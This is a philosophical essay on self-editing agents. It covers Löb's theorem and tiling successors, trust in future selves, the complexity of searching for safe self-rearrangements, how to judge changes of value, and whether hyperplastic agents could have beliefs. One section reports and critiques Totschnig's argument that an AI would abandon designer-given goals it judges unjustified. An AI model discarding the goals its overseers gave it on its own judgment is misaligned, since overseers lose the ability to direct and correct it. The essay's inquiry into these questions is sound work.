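The agent can prove that the successor will perform only acts that T proves safe. To conclude that such an act *b* is safe, the agent must also prove "if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for acts that it can already prove safe. If T proved it for every act, T would also prove that every act is safe, including jumping off a cliff. The agent can therefore be sure only of acts it has checked, but the point of building a cleverer successor was to avoid checking them all.

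Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents", which approve of successors like themselves. Some edits avoid the obstacle. For example, the agent can install the faster sorting routine after proving only that the two routines give the same results, without judging whether T is trustworthy. But the obstacle can also arise without an edit. An agent that required a proof that its future self was safe couldn't get one by leaving itself unchanged, because its future self would still rely on T.

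### Trusting too little and trusting too much

One remedy is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can prove that a successor using T₉₉ is safe. But that successor can approve only one that uses T₉₈, and the chain ends at T₀. Even an agent that started at level one million would reach T₀ in less than twelve days if it replaced itself once a second.

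Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that the agent should prove only that a proof of safety will exist when the successor acts. The agent can do this because the successor acts only on such proofs, and it never needs the step from "provable" to "true" that Löb's theorem blocks. Payor notes that the idea is not new. The approach lets the agent build successors indefinitely, but the agent never concludes that they are safe. Anyone who relies on the approach must draw that conclusion from their own confidence in T.

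An agent can also trust its successors too easily. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody presses a button, no matter when, and it trusts its successors completely. On the first day, it reasons that it needn't press the button because tomorrow's agent will make sure that somebody does. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. This is the procrastination paradox, in which agents that trust their future selves without reason may put off a task forever. Demski and Garrabrant think that a good theory has to avoid both this paradox and the inconsistency of agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning.

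A deadline would remove the paradox, since the last agent before it couldn't pass the task on. A descending chain of theories has the same effect because its length is limited. The agent that reaches T₀ has no successor it can trust, so it can't pass the task on either.

Because of Löb's theorem, an agent can also misjudge its present options. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and knows its own code. If it finds a proof that taking the five would get it more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If there were a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing", the program would find it and take the five. The statement would then be true, because the program wouldn't take the ten and logic counts a conditional as true when its first part is false. The program can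 follow this argument, so it can prove that if the statement has a proof, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Given enough time to search, the program finds it and takes the five.

An agent that assessed edits in this way might prove that an excellent edit would be disastrous and reject it, even though the proof worked only because the agent was going to reject the edit. Thinking for longer wouldn't reveal the mistake. Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do may not help either. If an agent always takes the left path, and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will expect going right to turn out badly. It could find out what the other path is really like by taking it occasionally, but an agent can't always undo an edit after trying it.

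### Trust based on probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation.

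For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $10. If it lands tails, she gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so a UDT agent pays.

Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If its utility depends only on how it behaves, it has no reason to edit itself. For any policy that includes an edit, another policy produces the same behavior without it. For example, instead of rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then act exactly as the rewired robot would have. The two policies have the same utility, so the edit can't be strictly better.

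They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation doesn't need to trust its later self, whereas real agents do. For example, you might plan your route through an unfamiliar city but rely on your later self to manage the details.

The main theorem therefore concerns an agent that chooses one response at a time, and such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a green button and a red one, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it chooses green the other time is less than one in three, whatever it chooses now, it will choose red. It would then have a reason to edit itself, so the theorem assumes that the agent faces no situations like this.

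The theorem also assumes that each edit changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and can't force further edits. It therefore covers only the finest edits, at least as measured by behaviour. The agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, though it doesn't have to know what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Given these assumptions and some others about fairness and self-knowledge, the agent never strictly prefers an edit to the best alternative.

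They hope to extend the theorem to larger edits but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent will never finish observing the consequences of an edit that permanently changes how it responds to infinitely many situations.

Another difficulty is that standard Bayesian theory assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including what any program it might install would do. Garrabrant and others dropped this assumption in their 2016 theory of logical induction. A logical inductor can be unsure about mathematical statements, and its probabilities for them improve as it thinks. It only has to be immune to guaranteed-win betting strategies that are easy enough to compute. This suits an agent that has the text of a program but hasn't worked out what the program does. But the inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for a UDT agent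 because it acts on its earliest beliefs. Demski and colleagues sketch some repairs without proving that they work.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to their paper, allows the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount *ε*, and shows that the agent might then prefer an edit, but by no more than *ε*. As the agent learns, its average error over time falls to zero. One version of the result requires the agent to keep trying every combination of responses, though less and less often. It can do this without making any edits, because an edit that changes only one response leads to the same result as simply giving that response.

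This is an advance, but the guarantee holds only on average. An agent could still occasionally prefer a bad edit, and a single irreversible one might do serious harm. The guarantee also requires the agent to keep exploring, but a realistic agent may edit away its tendency to explore.

### A model that includes itself

To target an edit, an agent needs a model of its own parts. In *Nietzschean Hyperagents*, Roden makes an excellent self-model one of the minimal conditions for being a hyperplastic agent, and adds that the agent would have to update it before every edit. But if the self-model is one of the agent's parts, a complete self-model has to cover itself. If it can't, the agent needs a second model to cover the first, a third to cover the second, and so on, and its calculations about itself would never end. Without claiming to have a solution, Roden mentions that the self-model might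 be able to model itself, or that the agent might keep it separate from the parts it can change.

Computer science supports, up to a point, the idea of a self-model that models itself. A program can contain a complete description of its own text if it uses the same passage as both instructions and data. The program that chose between two bills could know its own code this way, without an endless series of models. But a program's text can be much smaller than the full state of the machine running it. Suppose an agent's state takes 1,000 bits to describe and its self-model has only 400. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states but only 2⁴⁰⁰ possible models, so each model has to represent 2⁶⁰⁰ states on average. The model must leave something out, although the agent could examine a particular part in detail just before changing it.

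It is harder for an agent to predict itself than to describe itself. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, you have to map the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will see your map and deliberately build a different route, so no map you draw can be accurate. An agent that predicts what it will do after an edit, and can react to the prediction, may be in the same position. Turing also showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop, so no general method can predict what every possible rewrite would do.

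Demski and Garrabrant describe a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, which avoids some of these paradoxes by answering at random when any definite answer would refute itself. But agents that use it need unlimited computing power.

Keeping the self-model separate avoids the regress, but the agent then has a part it can't alter, so it isn't fully hyperplastic. It might get around this by copying the self-model, working from the copy while changing the original, and then switching back, so that no part is permanently unalterable. But to change the original sensibly, it would have to understand how its self-model works, so it would still need a model that could describe itself.

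If no strict laws connect physical states with mental ones, even an agent with a perfect physical model of itself might not be able to predict what it would believe or want after an edit.

### Searching for a safe arrangement

Even if the agent can tell whether it would survive any particular arrangement of its parts, it still has to find a good one. Roden imagines an agent with N parts that can go in N places in any order, which gives N! arrangements, or N × (N − 1) × … × 1. With only 60 parts, there are about 8 × 10⁸¹ arrangements. At a billion billion arrangements per second, checking them all would take more than 10⁴⁶ times the present age of the universe.

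Computer scientists call a method tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as the size cubed. For a problem with 60 parts, the cube is only 216,000. Roden considers this kind of complexity the strongest objection to the possibility of hyperplastic agents.

Roden replies that people already cope with the problem of keeping their beliefs coherent, which exhaustive search can't solve. In 1998, Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt described this problem as dividing a set of beliefs into those we accept and those we reject. Beliefs that support each other should end up on the same side, and beliefs that conflict on opposite sides. There are about 10¹⁸ ways to divide 60 beliefs, and people have thousands of beliefs. Following the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, Roden suggests that our brains might use an algorithm other than exhaustive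 search. A hyperplastic agent might do so too, since its problem may be no harder than ours.

This shows that the 60! calculation doesn't prove hyperplastic agents impossible. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because Thagard and Verbeurgt's result applies to the problem itself, not just to exhaustive search. They showed that maximising coherence is at least as hard as Max Cut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Max Cut is NP-hard. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time.

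People therefore probably don't maximise coherence in general. They may find imperfect solutions, or mostly face easy cases. A person can function with a few contradictory beliefs, whereas an agent with a slightly faulty arrangement might stop working. However, the agent only needs an arrangement it can survive, not the best one.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Five days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations built from additions and multiplications. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the result doesn't imply P ≠ NP, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. If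 P equals NP, an agent that could check an arrangement in polynomial time could also find a safe one in polynomial time, and much of the objection would disappear.

An agent also has the advantage of starting from an arrangement that works. There are only 1,770 ways to swap two of its 60 parts, so it could check them all before choosing one. However, a series of swaps that are each safe could still lead to an arrangement from which every further swap would be fatal. To avoid this, the agent would have to look several swaps ahead, and looking six ahead would mean checking about 3 × 10¹⁹ sequences.

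## By which values should a change of values be judged?

Even an agent that could foresee every effect of editing its values would need a standard for comparing the results. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates this with Aneri, who has two job offers, one from the police and one as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. The conservation job would give her some room for self-direction, but police work would give her very little, so with her present values conservation would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If Aneri trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity even more, and she will then be a little more satisfied than she would ever have been in conservation. Pettigrew cites psychological research from 2014 suggesting that the training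 causes this change.

Joining the police is a slow and coarse form of self-modification. An agent with finer control could make the same change in an afternoon, but it would still have to decide whether to judge the change by its current values, the values it would acquire, or something else.

### Present values or the successor's

Suppose the conservation job would leave Aneri's values unchanged and scores 10 by them. The police job would change her values, and it scores 2 by her present values and 15 by the new ones.

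Aneri should choose conservation if she judges by her present values, which favour it by 10 to 2. Those are the only values she has when she chooses, and the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem also judges every edit by its present values. But someone who always decides this way could treat their later self badly. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park at the age of ninety for an extra £50 now. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it then. If only his present tastes counted, he should pay.

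If each job is judged by the values Aneri would have while doing it, she should join the police, which scores 15 to the other job's 10. The hedonistic agent that rewrote its goal instead of playing chess used the same standard. Pettigrew rejects this standard because it ignores present values. Aneri hardly seems to value anything if she would give it up for any job that made her want something easier to get.

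People sometimes appeal to their later values by saying "I'll be glad I did it". In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. Her future gladness is a bad reason to conceive now, because she would be just as glad to have had a child conceived later, and at present she strongly prefers to wait.

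An agent that can edit its attitudes could make itself glad about anything. The same problem affects a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for government "nudges", which asks whether the people nudged approve afterwards. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get him to adopt a child. He comes to love the child so much that he is happy about the manipulation when he learns of it. In such cases, people approve only because their values have changed. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses a paper in which Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul raise this concern.

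Regret isn't a reliable test either. Suppose one pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers the first pill followed by lemon sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate ice cream. Either pill makes you prefer chocolate to lemon, so you will regret your dessert only if you choose the first option. But that option gives you a dessert you love, while the second gives you one you hate, so Pettigrew recommends the first. He compares how much each future self values the dessert it gets, and ignores how much it would value the one it didn't get.

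### Giving weight to both selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is a compromise. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and the present self decides for all of them. It uses its own beliefs about what will happen, but scores each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that the different selves give it. The average includes only selves who would exist in that outcome. He defends averaging on the grounds that, for any other compromise, some weighted average is closer to every self's utilities.

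Let *α* be the weight on Aneri's present values and 1 − *α* the weight on her later ones, leaving her past aside:

- Police: 2*α* + 15(1 − *α*) = 15 − 13*α*
- Conservation: 10*α* + 10(1 − *α*) = 10

She should join the police only if 15 − 13*α* is more than 10, which means *α* must be less than 5/13, or about 0.38.

| Weight on present values | Conservation | Police | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | Conservation |
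| 1/2 | 10 | 8.5 | Conservation |
| 5/13 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 1/4 | 10 | 11.75 | Police |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | Police |

Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few limits on the weights. Following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves one is more closely connected to, for instance through shared memories or values. His example is Fernando, who can now bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Fernando may give his retired self less weight because their values differ so much. Pettigrew adds that the more strongly the retired Fernando objects, the further apart their values are and the less weight the retired Fernando gets, so a successor can't determine the decision just by having extreme values.

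Whether this works depends on how quickly the weight falls. If the police job scores *x* by Aneri's later values, it wins whenever their weight is more than 8/(*x* − 2). At a score of 15 the weight must exceed 8/13, but at 802 anything over 1 per cent is enough. The weight therefore has to shrink at least as fast as the successor's enthusiasm grows. Otherwise, an agent that can choose how enthusiastic its successor will be can exploit the rule by making it enthusiastic enough.

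Fine edits also separate the kinds of connection that Pettigrew mentions. Someone who changes over thirty years loses memories and values together, while an agent that edits one value keeps all its memories. Its successor is then very close to it in memory but distant in values. Pettigrew measures the distance between values only over the outcomes at stake, so keeping many irrelevant tastes wouldn't make the successor count as close.

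Pettigrew acknowledges another problem with his rule: its advice can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In one example, if the only outcomes are being the parent of a girl called Sophie and not being her parent, adopting her scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. Once the outcomes also specify whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0. Under the coarse description, the score depends on what each later self will believe about Sophie, rather than on what the present self believes, as it does under the fine one. Pettigrew argues that he can solve the problem, but it is uncomfortable for agents whose values change with their beliefs.

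### Can two selves share a scale?

The figure of 5/13 holds only if a point is worth the same on Aneri's present scale of values as on her later one. We can't learn the conversion rate between the two scales from her choices at either time. If a later point is worth only half a present point, the police job's 15 becomes 7.5, and no weighting can make it the better option. In 2015 the philosopher R. A. Briggs raised this problem for comparisons between the selves of one person. Economists had long faced it in comparing different people.

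Comparing scores is harder between selves than within a fixed group of people. If we add 10 to every score that one member of a committee gives, every option gains equally and the committee's choice stays the same. But Aneri's police self exists only if she joins the police, so adding 10 to that self's scores benefits only the police job and raises the threshold from 5/13 to 15/23. We therefore have to fix the zero of the scale as well as its unit.

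One proposal assigns a value of 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining new horrors. Each one becomes the new 0 on his scale and raises the values of his other outcomes, so lemon ice cream becomes more valuable to him whenever he thinks of a worse torture. An agent that can edit its imagination could raise its score in the same way without improving its life.

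Things whose value hasn't changed can give the old and new scales a common unit. If Aneri still prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla by the same amount, that difference can serve as the unit. An agent that alters a single term of an explicit utility function could find such a unit with almost no extra work, because it leaves the other terms alone. But the zero remains unsettled, because every complete life open to Aneri contains more or less conformity, so she will value each of them differently after the change.

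Pettigrew suggests that she compare differences instead. She might judge that joining the police raised the value she gives one complete outcome by as much as she used to prefer that outcome to another. Two judgements of this kind would fix both the zero and the unit. They make sense if, as Pettigrew holds, the strength of a desire is a real quantity that shows in the risks people take and in how disappointed they are when they fail. Someone who thinks utilities only summarise choices will deny that such judgements can be correct. Self-editing makes the disagreement harder to settle, because if an agent could double the intensity of its disappointments without changing its choices, it would be unclear whether its desires had become stronger.

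### Preferences about preferences, and values that could be mistaken

Perhaps the agent should ask which values it would like to have. Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1974 about a smoker who prefers smoking but would prefer to prefer abstaining. Harry Frankfurt had already made such second-order desires central to his account of persons in 1971. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it a little less and frivolity a little more. He could make this change by spending time with his friend Gail.

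Giang could reasonably edit himself even if he judges the edit only by his present values, because those values include a view about what he should value. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such agents. Second-order preferences explain why some agents would change their values, but they are still present values. They don't help an agent decide whether to edit itself if it likes its present values now and would like its new ones just as much after the edit. Pettigrew's usual examples are like this, since parents tend to be glad they care about their children.

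He also doubts that second-order preferences should take priority. If someone enjoys spy novels but wishes they enjoyed Virginia Woolf, they could remove the conflict by learning to like Woolf or by giving up the wish as snobbish. Coherence doesn't favour either solution. An agent with fine control over its values could carry out either in a moment, and could make any value pass the test of endorsement by installing the endorsement along with the value.

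Frankfurt's defenders might say that endorsement counts only after the agent has thought carefully about the facts and its own motives. This makes the test harder to pass by trickery, and careful thought may well expose circular preferences or a desire based on a false belief. But once those faults are gone, the agent needs some further standard to improve its values through reflection, and Pettigrew asks whether that standard would be the old values or the new ones.

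A philosopher who believes that some things are valuable whatever anyone prefers has an answer. On this view, which Pettigrew discusses under the name "objectivism", Aneri's utilities are her best estimates of how valuable things really are. If she is unsure which of several utility functions is the correct one, her own utility for an outcome should be:

sum of (probability that a function is correct × utility that this function gives the outcome)

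A change of values is then a change of belief, and she should treat it as she would any other. If she knew that more evidence would convince her that police work was worthwhile, she should already be convinced. An edit is different, because it would convince her whether or not police work was worthwhile. Her successor's enthusiasm would be no better evidence than a belief she had given herself with a drug.

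Objectivism therefore gives the agent a principled reason to trust changes in its values that come from learning and to distrust those it merely installs. But Pettigrew finds the view implausibly strong, since it requires a single correct utility function. The agent would also need a reason to care about objective value, and it might lack that reason or remove it by modifying itself.

### Valuing what one can't yet appreciate

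All these calculations require a score for the edited life, which the agent may not know how to supply. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that we can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and that these experiences also change what we care about. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Someone without children can't learn what it will be like for them by imagining it, so they don't know what score to give it. Pettigrew adds emigration, falling in love and learning that one has a terminal illness.

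Decision theory can treat the missing number as one more uncertainty. If Aneri thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her later self would score police work at 15 and a 40 per cent chance that it would score it at −5, the expected score is 7, so she should turn the job down even if only her later values count. Such probabilities would probably have to come from other people's experiences, and Paul thinks that someone who relies on them for such a personal decision loses touch with their own point of view.

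An agent that writes its own utility function would face an odd version of the problem. It would know that its successor would give a certain kind of music a utility of 15, because it chose the number, but it might not know what was good about the music.

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people usually acquire values gradually, and that we misdescribe this if we look for a single moment of choice. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses students who take a music appreciation class before they can fully appreciate the music. A student may listen to get a good grade or a bar of chocolate, but also because she suspects that there is something in the symphony that she can't yet hear. Callard calls this second kind of reason "proleptic". The student acts for a value that she understands only vaguely and expects to understand better as a result.

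An instant edit would give the student the love of music without this process. She could lose something as a result, because appreciating a symphony involves hearing how its parts fit together, and the desire to listen would not by itself give her that skill. But fine control need not replace aspiration. She could sharpen her attention slightly, listen again, and then decide whether to go further. This would still be much like learning, as long as what she heard could lead her to stop.

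### Gandhi and the million-dollar pills

Small steps are dangerous when each one weakens the agent's reason to stop. In a thought experiment from Scott Alexander's online essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want people to die. He is then offered the same sum to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

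Alexander supposes that each successive version of Gandhi would be comfortable with becoming 5 per cent more murderous, but no more. The original Gandhi would like to stop after five pills. But the version who decides about the sixth pill is 95 per cent Gandhi. He cares slightly less about pacifism and wouldn't mind taking another five, and as this repeats he eventually rampages through Delhi.

We can put some figures on this. Let each million be worth 1 to Gandhi, and let a loss of *d* percentage points of reluctance cost him *d*²/10, measured from wherever he is when he decides. His gains and losses are then:

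- One pill: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9
- Five pills: 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, the most he can gain
- Ten pills: 10 − 10 = 0
- A hundred pills: 100 − 1,000 = −900

If Gandhi considers the pills one at a time, each is worth 0.9 by the values he holds when he takes it, so he takes all hundred. By his original values, the result is −900.

Foresight changes his choice. We can work backwards from the last pill, assuming that he refuses whenever he has nothing to gain. A Gandhi with fewer than ten points of reluctance left will sell them all, because the money is worth more to him than they are. With exactly ten left, he would only break even, so he stops. Knowing this, a Gandhi with between ten and twenty points will sell down to ten, while one with exactly twenty will stop. The same reasoning applies at every multiple of ten. The original Gandhi sees that one pill would lead to ten, for a total gain of 0, so he refuses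 the first one.

Gandhi avoids becoming a murderer, but he also gives up the gain of 2.5 from taking just five pills. To get it, he needs a commitment device. Alexander suggests that he swear an oath to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, the new Gandhi would be eager to make the same arrangement at 90 per cent.

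Fine granularity matters because a Gandhi who could only take the large pill would never start. Small steps do harm only if the values used to judge them change along the way. If each successive Gandhi judged the pills by the original's values, he would stop after five, without any oath. If each gave equal weight to the original's values and his own, he would stop after nine, still slightly better off by the original's standards. Many philosophers think that values one has abandoned shouldn't count. Pettigrew disagrees, partly because the present self may benefit from sacrifices a past self made. If an agent edits itself often, giving weight to its past values would also limit how far it could drift.

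### Wanting what one already has

An agent that dislikes its situation can change the situation or the dislike. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour as a model of "adaptive preferences", which form without the person's knowledge and make what is out of reach seem worse. Elster contrasted these with people's deliberate attempts to shape their own character, which are more likely to make what is within reach seem better. A self-editing agent would change its preferences deliberately, so it wouldn't be deceiving itself as the fox does, but it might still give up too easily on changing its situation.

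Pettigrew shows how easily this could happen if past, present and future selves had equal weight. Suppose life in an oppressive society scores 2 for someone who objects to it, and activism could raise this to 6. That person could instead come to value the oppression. Their past and present selves would still score that life at 2, but if their future self scored it at more than 14, the average would be more than 6, and averaging would favor adapting over activism. Pettigrew calls such advice monstrous in some cases. He would give less weight to selves with distant values, and he considers giving none to a self whose values are impermissible. The second remedy requires a standard of permissible values that doesn't come from the selves whose scores he averages.

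Adapting isn't always wrong. Someone who has lost their hearing may do well to stop minding that they can't go to concerts. It matters whether the agent could have changed the situation, and whether the dislike was a response to something bad.

Some writers fear that this degree of control would make life meaningless. *Hyperagency and the Good Life* (Danaher 2014) examines the objection that "hyperagency", or control over virtually all of one's beliefs, desires, moods and dispositions, would undermine the conditions for a worthwhile life. This is much the same power as Roden's "hyperplasticity", but Danaher defines it by control over mental states rather than physical parts. *Hyperagency as a Core Attraction and Repellant for Transhumanism* (More 2013) traces similar concerns in Michael Sandel and Leon Kass to a fear that human nature and personal identity will lose all shape. In an article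 for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Danaher adds that Sandel and Michael Hauskeller worry less about creating real hyperagents than about people coming to believe they are hyperagents.

The objection is strongest against an agent that uses its power whenever life becomes difficult. If it deletes every ambition that becomes hard to pursue, it will never achieve anything that takes persistence. But an agent can have this power without using it, and a marriage isn't meaningless just because either partner could leave. As the argument for goal preservation shows, an agent that cares about a project also has a reason not to delete that concern.

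A hyperagent can judge a change to some of its values by the others it has at the time, and it can reconsider each of its values this way. This answers a subtler version of the objection, which is that a hyperagent would have no basis for choosing its values because it could change whatever it relied on. That would be true if it had to choose all its values at once.

### Can an agent discover that its goal was wrong?

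So far, the agent has changed its values because it expected to gain by some standard. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that an intelligent agent might also revise its final goal because its understanding of the world has changed. He calls the usual argument for goal preservation "the finality argument" and objects that it treats an agent's goal as entirely separate from its beliefs.

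An agent's beliefs affect how it interprets its goal. Totschnig borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen about an agent that wants to make as many paper clips as possible. If it uses up all the paper, and all the people who could clip it, do the objects it makes still count as paper clips? A precise technical definition would only postpone the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose an eighteenth-century designer had built an agent to remove phlogiston, the substance that fire was supposed to release, from the air. If the agent then learned modern chemistry, it might conclude that its goal was meaningless, or it might start adding oxygen.

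Bostrom would say that the agent had discovered what its goal meant without changing it. Totschnig accepts that the goal may remain the same in name, but thinks that for practical purposes the agent is deciding what its goal will be. Totschnig has found a gap in the standard of present values. The old utility function scored outcomes in terms of phlogiston and doesn't determine which translation into terms of oxygen is correct. The agent can't settle this by asking which translation would best serve its present values, because the translation determines what those values are.

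Totschnig also argues that beliefs affect whether an agent regards its goal as valid. In his view, a general intelligence would understand that goals need some justification in terms of values and that a goal without one has no authority, so he expects it to adopt only goals that seem valid to it. He thinks people sometimes change the direction of their lives for this reason, and not only because their psychology is messy. He believes a general intelligence would change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from its own will.

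Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but he infers motivation from understanding too quickly. An agent could know that nothing justified making paper clips and still make them, because its utility function rewards paper clips, not justified goals. He can rule this out only if recognizing that a goal is groundless can motivate an agent by itself, which depends on what normative reasons are. His conclusion is least convincing if values come from the agent's own will, because an agent that looked for the source of its values might find that it had willed paper clips all along.

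In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis agrees with Totschnig that goals can change, but for different reasons. Dennis points out that the finality argument assumes a perfect predictive model, which no agent could have, because such a model would have to be as complex as reality itself. An agent that never chose to change its utility function might still change it by accident. Many practical designs also don't simply maximise expected utility. They may accept a good-enough option when time is short, or prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score. Dennis thinks such an agent might sometimes change its utility function on purpose.

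Accidental changes show that goals can be unstable, but not that an agent could have a good reason to revise them. Dennis comes closer to Totschnig's concern when she questions whether autonomy requires a changeable final goal. She imagines an agent whose highest goal is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips for a while, judges that there are enough, and moves on to something more useful. Its highest goal never changes, but most people would probably call it autonomous.

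Totschnig would presumably reply that the agent is free to choose everything except what matters most. But "serve humanity" is so open to interpretation that the agent could change almost everything it does and still keep that goal as worded. If it came to believe that serving people meant leaving them alone, one observer could say that it had come to understand its goal and another that it had adopted a new one, but both would predict the same behaviour.

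## Can an agent that can edit any part of itself still have beliefs and reasons?

Aneri could compare her two jobs because she had some idea of what each would lead her to want. An agent needs such a forecast to judge a change of values by any standard, or to keep the values it has. Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent, which can alter any part of itself in as much detail as it likes, could not make these forecasts. He thinks it would have no use for the idea that it believes or wants anything, and that it could not see itself as acting on reasons.

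His target is intentional psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. We expect a friend to bring an umbrella because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If the forecast was for sun, we can also ask why she expected rain, and she should be able to give some sort of answer. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called this practice of justifying and answering for beliefs and actions the space of reasons.

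### Mental events without mental laws

Roden takes his main premise from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held three claims that seem to conflict. The first is that mental and physical events cause one another. The second is that wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. The third is that there are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain mental events. In Roden's example, Helen sees blood in the kitchen and this causes her to believe that Justin was murdered. The second claim implies that a strict law covers this case, which the third seems to rule out.

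Davidson answers that a law covers two events only under certain descriptions. Helen's belief is also an event in her brain, and a physical law may connect that event, described physically, with the blood. But there is no law that people who see blood in kitchens come to believe there has been a murder. Davidson called his position anomalous monism. It is monism because every mental event is a physical event, and anomalous because no strict laws govern mental events described in mental terms.

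Davidson argues that there are no such laws because we attribute beliefs to people in bulk, considering whether they make sense together. Suppose Helen says there is a murderer in the house and then goes to make tea. Perhaps she doesn't believe it, or she believes it and is in shock, or by "the murderer" she means the cat. Each reading changes what else we should take her to think, and we settle on the one that makes the best sense of her overall. Nothing in physics works like this, and physical laws can be stated in purely physical terms. But we may always have to revise our attribution of a belief because of something else the person says or does. A proposed law tying a brain state to a belief could therefore fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the brain state.

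Roden assumes, without defending it, that Davidson's view is right, and asks what would follow for an agent that can edit itself. He concedes that some kinds of reduction don't require laws linking the mental to the physical, and that perhaps no science is as self-contained as Davidson takes physics to be.

### The argument step by step

With a couple of unstated steps filled in, the argument of the 2015 paper runs like this:

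1. Every mental event is a physical event, and what an agent believes and wants depends on its physical state.
2. No laws connect physical descriptions of the agent with descriptions of what it believes and wants.
3. A hyperplastic agent can alter any of the physical states on which its beliefs and desires depend. For each belief it has, some edit within its power would end that belief.
4. To predict what it will believe or want after an edit, it must infer this from the edit's physical results, either by a law or by a rough generalisation from past edits.
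5. There are no such laws, and generalisations that held in one phase of its existence may not hold in the next, because its structure keeps changing.
6. So it can't reliably predict what it will believe or want after an edit.
7. So it can't rely on generalisations such as "I will go on believing this unless I find evidence against it".
8. Intentional psychology depends on such generalisations, so it is useless to the agent and to anyone else who tries to understand the agent.

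The seventh step is the most dramatic. Someone who believes that Lima is the capital of Peru can expect to go on believing it, because the evidence is excellent and contrary evidence is unlikely to turn up. A hyperplastic agent can't expect this, because an edit it makes to improve its balance might also remove the belief, however strong the evidence for it.

Roden calls the result "instrumental" elimination, to distinguish it from the theory that beliefs do not exist. He claims that hyperplastic agents would have no use for talk of beliefs, and would need a quite different vocabulary to understand themselves and each other. This could be true even if beliefs are real and talk of them works well for us.

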